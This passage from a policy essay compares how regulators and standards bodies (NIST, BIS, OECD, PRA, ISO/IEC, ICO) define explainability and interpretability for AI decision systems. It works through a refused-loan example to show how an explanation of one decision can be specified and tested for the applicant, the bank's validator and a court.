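All three customers get the same sentence, although C pays more than twice as much as B. B, who has an excellent record, might well read it as a complaint about bad driving. Printing the amounts with their signs would fix this at no cost, but not the deeper faults of such methods. For example, a correct share may reveal nothing about what would happen if the customer changed something.

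In another of the paper's samples, a chatbot tells the customer that it is 85% confident in its answer about a policy and offers to pass the question to a person. That may be useful, but it isn't an explanation, because it gives no reason for the answer. In a footnote to these samples, the IAIS warns that the tools have relevant limitations which insurers must document. A supervisor who reads the samples but skips the footnote could easily approve a file just because it contains a chart.

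Asking banks for several explanation methods, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest, helps only if someone has decided beforehand what each method is for. Methods often disagree, so a bank that uses four can show the supervisor whichever result it prefers. A better check is to treat the explanation as a prediction and test it. If a chart indicates that lower debt would have led to approval, the examiner can pick fifty refused applicants, lower the debt in each file, rerun the model and count how many the bank would now accept. This requires access to the model and perhaps an afternoon. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, already does something similar. Where a firm has to justify decisions to outsiders, FINMA looks at what drives the model and how the model behaves under different conditions.

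## Writing definitions that lawyers, engineers and the public can share

A supervisor can test an explanation only after settling what the bank had to explain and to whom, and official definitions of explainability differ on both points. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, defines explainability as how a system made a decision and interpretability as why. A paper by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) reverses these meanings and acknowledges the difference in a footnote. NIST is revising its framework, so its wording may change.

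### When "how" and "why" change places

In the NIST report *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Broniatowski (2021) uses research in psychology to argue for NIST's version. People take in both the exact details of what they read or hear and its *gist*, or simple meaning, and they usually prefer to decide from the gist. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's computer has detected irregular fuel flow, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

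Broniatowski applies this to a refused tenancy. The explanation is that a logistic regression with certain weights, applied to the applicant's figures, gives a probability of success below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks like a risk because they have no rental history. A person can act on that interpretation without knowing any statistics. In the BIS paper's terms, the weights come under interpretability and the missing rental history under explainability.

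Suppose a bank's contract requires a software company to supply an "explainable" credit model. The bank is using the BIS definition, but the company follows NIST's and delivers forty pages of formulas, with no reasons that the bank could put in a refusal letter. The bank will notice the problem when it tries to write its first letter, but each side can honestly claim to have read the contract correctly.

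The opposite mix-up is harder to notice. Suppose the company sells a black box model with a separate tool that writes clear letters to applicants. It calls the system "interpretable" in NIST's sense, because applicants can make sense of the results. A supervisor who uses the BIS terms takes that word in the bank's file to mean that staff can follow the model's inner workings. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect interpretable models to cause regulators fewer problems, so the supervisor may order fewer tests of the black box model.

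Neither text binds a bank by itself, but a bank can write either definition into its contracts and internal policies. Swapping the two words would not fully reconcile the texts. Broniatowski says an interpretation relates an output to the system's purpose. A model meant to sort job applications by merit fails at its purpose if it sorts them by age, however well its mechanism works. NIST's interpretability therefore overlaps with justifiability, which the BIS definition of "why" mostly leaves out.

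The question words "how" and "why" also overlap. An applicant who asks "How did you come to refuse me?" expects the same answer as one who asks "Why did you refuse me?" In Broniatowski's own examples, one explanation for the refused tenancy is a landlord's statement that people without a rental history are riskier, which contains the same reason as the interpretation.

### Who has to understand

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines explainability in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* as enabling the people affected by an outcome to understand how the system arrived at it. But the information it suggests giving them includes the main factors in the decision, or why a similar-looking case turned out differently, and both would count as answers to "why" in the BIS paper. The OECD also wants the information to help people challenge the outcome.

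Bank supervisors have defined explainability with other audiences in mind. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the OCC's 2021 handbook, which the agency has since withdrawn, defined it as the extent to which "bank personnel" reasonably understand a system's decision processes and outcomes. A lender could have met that definition without telling applicants anything. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The Bank of England's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) sets out the PRA's expectations, which cover any model that informs a business decision, whatever its technology.

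In September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical specification, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. Its introduction notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses explainability as an umbrella term.

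| Source | What explainability concerns | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | The mechanisms behind a system's operation | No particular audience |
| Pérez-Cruz and colleagues | Why a model produced an output | A human |
| US regulatory agencies, 2021 | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | No particular audience |
| OCC handbook, 2021 | Decision processes and outcomes | Bank staff |
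| PRA | A model's workings | No particular audience, but in non-technical terms |
| OECD | How a system arrived at an outcome | People the outcome affects |
| ISO/IEC, 2025 | The reasons for a system's behaviour | Whichever audience the user of the definition specifies |

The differences in the last column probably matter more than the fact that the definitions swap "how" and "why". A careful reader can translate one vocabulary into the other, but changing the terms in a document written for validators doesn't make it a letter that a refused applicant can use.

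### What ISO and IEC count as a reason

The 2025 specification builds on an earlier standard on AI terms, ISO/IEC 22989. According to *Explainability of artificial intelligence systems*, an article by the French telecoms company Orange, that standard defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. The technology trade association ITI (2022) uses the same definition and adds that such an account is not an argument that the decision was the best one, which separates explaining a decision from defending it.

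The draft of the newer text is less strict. In March 2025 ISO/IEC proposed to distinguish a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a *justification*, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the information affected it. An *explanation* could express either.

Under the draft wording, the official who put a friend first on the transplant list, and only then learned that the friend was the sickest patient, could call the illness an explanation of the ranking. A US lender could not use a reason it found after the decision in a refusal notice, because the notice must give the actual reasons for the refusal. The specification is meant to help organisations comply with regulation, so a lender that uses it should check which kind of reason the relevant law requires.

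The draft's "justification" is also weaker than justifiability, because information can be enough to choose a decision without being a legally or morally acceptable ground for it.

The draft makes another distinction that deserves wider use. It calls a system a *closed box* if outsiders can obtain only its outputs, and an *opaque box* if its structure doesn't hold its decision process in an intelligible form. These roughly match the secret and the overly complicated models that Rudin groups together as black boxes. Separate names could help lawmakers see that a duty to disclose addresses only secrecy.

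Some of the confusion comes from ordinary language. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) uses "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, after finding in an American dictionary that "explain" and "interpret" are synonyms in English. It adds that in French, "interpretable" describes something one can give a meaning to, which would connect it with understanding a particular decision. The paper also treats "local" and "post hoc" explanations as the same kind, whereas Pérez-Cruz and colleagues divide post hoc methods into local and global ones.

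Beaudouin and colleagues consider such differences unimportant except as evidence that no consensus exists. That is reasonable in a research paper, which can define its own terms. It is riskier in a contract, because the parties may not discover that they disagree until after the bank has bought the model.

### What two citizens' juries preferred

Experts wrote all these definitions, but members of the public may want something else. In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and its research partners held two citizens' juries, in Coventry and Manchester. Each jury of 18 people spent five days hearing and discussing evidence.

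The jurors compared three imaginary AI systems, in which greater accuracy came with less explanation. They voted on which system they preferred for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys with patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding who could enter a rehabilitation programme instead of facing criminal charges. For the two medical uses, they favoured accuracy. For shortlisting applicants and deciding who could enter rehabilitation, they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy. Van der Veer and colleagues published the results in 2021.

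Those who voted for accuracy pointed to the effects of a wrong decision and to more efficient services. Those who voted for explanation thought that it could help rejected people improve their chances and make it easier for staff to find and correct bias. An explanation may be useful to an unsuccessful job applicant who soon has to apply elsewhere, while a person who has had a stroke mostly needs the right treatment quickly.

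The juries are good evidence that people want different amounts of explanation in different settings, but weaker evidence for accepting unexplained models in medicine. The organisers fixed the trade-off between accuracy and explanation in advance, although readable models are sometimes just as accurate, as the pneumonia model was. "Accurate" also has no settled meaning in kidney allocation until someone decides whether to prioritise need or benefit, as in the dispute over livers.

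### Six kinds of explanation

The ICO drew on the juries when it wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They published it in 2020 as *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. Instead of offering a single definition of a good explanation, it describes six types. Applied to the lender that takes five points off for an old phone, they look like this:

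| Type | What the lender would explain |
|---|---|
| Rationale | The phone penalty took the applicant's score from 30 to 25, below the passing mark |
| Responsibility | Who built the formula, who runs it, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which facts the lender used and where it got them |
| Fairness | What it did to check for bias, and whether it treated this applicant equitably |
| Safety and performance | How accurately and reliably the score predicts unpaid loans |
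| Impact | How it considered the effects of refusals on applicants and on society |

Only the first type gives the reasons for an output, which is the narrow sense of "explanation". The data explanation is the most likely to expose a wrong record, and the fairness and impact explanations can be used in a justification. The list makes it harder for a lender to answer every question with a table of weights.

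The Alan Turing Institute uses "transparency" for both the practices behind a system and the content and justification of its results. Under this definition, an organisation has to show that the design process and the decision are "sustainable, safe, fair". NIST uses the word more narrowly, for the question of "what happened" in a system. A public office that promises transparency may therefore be promising anything from a short notice to a full defence of its policy.

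How much an organisation should explain depends partly on what is at stake. The ICO's *Task 3 build*, the part about choosing a model, contrasts a complex model that sorts applicants at a licensing agency with one that sorts patients in an emergency department. Matching the explanation to the stakes is sensible, but it leaves the organisation to decide what matters most. A lender could document responsibility and performance well and give little attention to fairness.

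The section on impact in the ICO's *The principles to follow* has a different weakness. It rightly says that people can't hold an AI system itself accountable for its effects, and then suggests that reflecting on these effects helps an organisation explain that its use of AI "will not harm or impair" people's wellbeing. But refusing a loan can harm someone even when the refusal is correct. In an honest impact explanation, the organisation would admit the harm and give its reasons for accepting it.

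### Fourteen experts and a French welfare system

*Two Means to an End Goal* reports online interviews, each about 90 minutes long, with 14 experts in AI regulation from several disciplines. The experts first sorted 40 cards into groups they defined themselves. Each card named a way to explain or contest a decision, such as "Disclosing the algorithm to experts" or "Requesting new decisions". They then discussed a real system from the French family benefits agency, which estimates how likely each recipient is to have committed fraud. They had to advise both the agency and a fictional recipient whom the system had flagged.

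The French system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. It uses logistic regression, which specialists can read fairly easily. In 2024, civil society organisations accused it of discriminating against marginalised groups, so the dispute was about more than whether the model could be read.

In the interviews, the experts drew three distinctions that most official definitions leave out. The first was between descriptive and normative explainability, which resembles the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. They also distinguished challenges in court from those made through other channels, and individual action from group action.

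The last distinction helps decide what information to provide. A flagged recipient needs to know which facts raised their score, while a group that suspects discrimination needs figures for thousands of recipients, which a letter to an individual would not contain. Robodebt recipients won individual cases at the tribunal for years while the Australian government continued the scheme. The experts also thought that neither explainability nor contestability works if the policy behind a system is flawed, and Robodebt supports that view too.

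Since all 14 were specialists, the study can't show what people receiving benefits would understand or use. Earlier research it cites is mixed. In one study, explanations alone did not lead people to question the decision process as a whole, but in another, counterfactual explanations did, because they revealed inconsistencies in the system. In design workshops on ways to contest decisions, participants often proposed features closer to explanations. Ordinary users apparently don't separate explanation from contesting a decision as neatly as lawyers do, so an office should let people ask for reasons and object in the same place.

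The study also examines *translation*, its term for how different groups turn a general principle into something they can use. Its example is the mobile phone, which engineers see as part of a network, privacy advocates as a surveillance risk and teenagers as a status symbol. For explainability, someone must be responsible for turning the legal text into instructions for engineers. Otherwise, the lawyers may assume that the engineers know what "meaningful" requires, and the engineers may assume that the lawyers have checked.

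### Starting from the situation

Beaudouin and colleagues, a team at Télécom Paris, propose a method for that job which combines technical, legal and economic questions. It has three steps:

1. Describe the context: who will receive the explanation, how people use the system, what harm it could do and what the law requires.
2. Examine which technical tools are available, including post hoc methods and models that combine machine learning with explicit rules.
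3. Choose the global and local explanations to provide, taking their costs into account.

The order is the best part of the method. A lender that starts with the tools may buy software that produces SHAP charts before working out who needs them. Beaudouin and colleagues illustrate the alternative with a partly self-driving car that fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver only needs to know that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that they can brake. Investigators need detailed records of everything the software did, so neither explanation would be useful to the other reader.

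The costs are more controversial. Beaudouin and colleagues identify seven kinds, including the cost of creating and storing records of decisions, and hold that explanations are socially useful only when their total benefits exceed their costs. Suppose giving specific reasons costs a lender €2 per refusal, and one refused applicant in 200 uses them to correct a mistake, which is worth €300 to the applicant. Explaining 200 refusals costs €400 and brings €300 in benefits, so on this calculation the lender should not explain them, even though one applicant would lose a loan because of a wrong record.

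The calculation leaves out at least one benefit that is hard to value in money: a lender may drop a bad rule if it has to tell customers about it. Beaudouin and colleagues also include the law in the first step and recognise that it often requires an explanation without specifying the details. On that reading, the calculation is a reasonable way to choose between a letter, a website and a phone line, but a poor way to decide whether somebody with a legal right to reasons should get any.

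### A definition with blanks to fill in

In *Exploring Explainability*, a 2021 paper on software requirements, Chazette, Brunotte and Speith propose a definition that works for any reader. A system $S$ is explainable in some aspect $X$, to an addressee $A$, in a context $C$, if some explainer $E$ can give information $I$ that enables the addressee to understand that aspect:

$$\text{explainable}(S, X, A, C) \iff \exists E,\, I : \text{in } C,\ E \text{ gives } A \text{ the information } I,\ \text{which enables } A \text{ to understand } X$$

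The symbol $\exists$ means "there is". Under this definition, we can't say whether a model is explainable without more information, just as we can't say whether Vienna is far away without a starting point.

Filling in the blanks removes most of the conflict between NIST and the BIS paper. In NIST's definition of explainability, the aspect is the system's mechanism, while in the BIS paper's definition it is the reasons for an output. If a contract names the aspect, its drafters don't need to choose between the two vocabularies. The OCC handbook and the OECD principle no longer conflict either, because the handbook concerns bank staff and the principle concerns the people a decision affects.

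The definition is still too weak to serve as a legal requirement, because it only requires that a suitable explainer exist. If a patient statistician could teach an applicant to read the lender's formula in a week, the formula would be explainable to that applicant in that context, even if the lender never offered help. A law has to state who must explain and by when. It also needs a test of whether the explanation succeeded, since people can feel they understand an account that is false or leaves out the main point. An applicant can also fully understand the phone penalty without learning whether the lender is allowed to impose it.

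A usable specification therefore also needs to state the purpose of the explanation, how to test whether it worked, and the standard that the decision itself must meet.

### One refusal, three readers

The applicant in the phone example has an income of 30, a debt of 5 and an old phone, and scores 25 when the passing mark is 30. Suppose the applicant is in the EU and takes the refusal to court. A specification for this one decision could look like this:

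| | Applicant | Bank validator | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | What led to the refusal and what would have changed it | The whole formula and the evidence for each part | Whether the phone changed this decision, and why the lender uses it |
| Context | A letter read at home, with no access to the model | A review before launch, with access to the model and data | A dispute, with evidence from both sides |
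| Explainer | The lender's customer staff | The developers | The lender, and an independent expert if necessary |
| Purpose | To decide whether to object or reapply | To decide whether the lender may start using the formula | To decide whether the refusal was lawful |
| Test of success | Readers correctly predict the result of changed applications | The validator recalculates past scores and gets the same results | The expert can confirm the stated reason by rerunning the application |
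| Standard of justification | A stated reason for counting phones, which the applicant can dispute | Old phones predict unpaid loans among people with the same income and debt | The information is relevant, necessary and proportionate, and the rule doesn't discriminate unlawfully |

The lender can carry out the applicant's test before it sends any letters. It shows a draft to 20 people who resemble its customers and asks whether it would approve the same applicant after each of these changes:

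| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A newer phone | 30 | Approve |
| No debt | 30 | Approve |
| An income of 40 | 30 | Approve |
| An income of 35 | 27.5 | Refuse |
| A newer phone, bought by adding 1 to the debt | 29 | Refuse |

Suppose the draft reads: "Your income was too low. With an income of 40, we would have approved the loan." Readers can probably answer the questions about income, but they can only guess about the phone and the debt. A better draft would mention the phone penalty and add that a newer phone, no debt or an income of 40 would each have been enough. Some readers would still get the last question wrong, because they wouldn't know from the letter that borrowing for the phone would cancel the benefit. The lender can then add that warning.

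It also needs a pass mark. If it requires at least 16 correct answers out of 20 on every question, a letter that leaves readers guessing will rarely pass. The chance of 16 or more correct answers to one yes-or-no question by coin toss is

$$\sum_{k=16}^{20} \binom{20}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{6{,}196}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.6\%$$

The lender has to apply the mark to each question separately. Otherwise, good answers about income could hide that nobody understood the penalty.

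This resembles what the ISO/IEC draft calls *behavioural accuracy*, which is how closely the decisions an explanation would lead to match those the system makes. The result depends heavily on which cases the tester picks. If the lender tested only changes in income, the first draft would pass.

The lender could pass every test of explanation in the table and still lose in court, for example if the validator finds that owning an old phone predicts nothing once income and debt are known. If the specification had no separate entry for justification, the lender's file would record only the tests it passed.

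### One legal definition or one for each use

With a single legal definition, people would know what to expect from a bank, a hospital or a public office, and a company that sells to all three could prepare its documents once. A court's decision about one kind of case would help settle others. Separate definitions for each use also leave gaps. The Austrian customer who couldn't get a €10 phone contract would gain little from a good definition of explainability in consumer credit if her contract didn't count as credit.

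But a definition that covers every use can be too vague to help anyone. The phrase "meaningful information" is broad, and Europe's top court had to explain what it required in the same customer's case. To make the definition more precise, lawmakers would have to choose a reader and a purpose, because a mortgage applicant and an emergency doctor need different information. The OECD also warns that requiring explainability can make some systems less accurate, because developers may have to limit the variables to a number that humans can understand. It adds that the costs can fall more heavily on smaller companies.

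The dispute is partly about two different things, a definition and a duty. A country can define kilometres per hour once and still set different speed limits for motorways and school streets. Similarly, a law could adopt the definition with blanks for all uses, and regulators could fill them in separately for credit, medicine and benefits. Unlike speed, explainability has no agreed unit of measurement, so each regulator would also have to specify a test.

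*Two Means to an End Goal* expects public institutions, standards bodies, companies and civil society groups to settle much of what the legal principles mean in practice. But if the phone lender could fill in the blanks itself, it might name its board as the addressee and overall accuracy as the aspect, and truthfully report that its system was explainable. For decisions with serious effects on people, the law should therefore require at least that the decision subject always be among the addressees and that the explanation be true of the decision actually made. Regulators who know the field can set the other entries.

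The shared definition of explainability should not include a standard of justification. Credit law, medical ethics and discrimination law have different standards for good reasons, and drafters can't choose between them by defining explainability. A law can still require an institution to state which standard it relies on and how its decision meets that standard.

This would leave the existing texts in use for years, and contracts and policies already contain the words "explainable" and "interpretable". Banks can replace those words with the question they want answered without waiting for regulators to agree. NIST could also use its current revision to warn readers that some financial regulators use the two terms the other way round.
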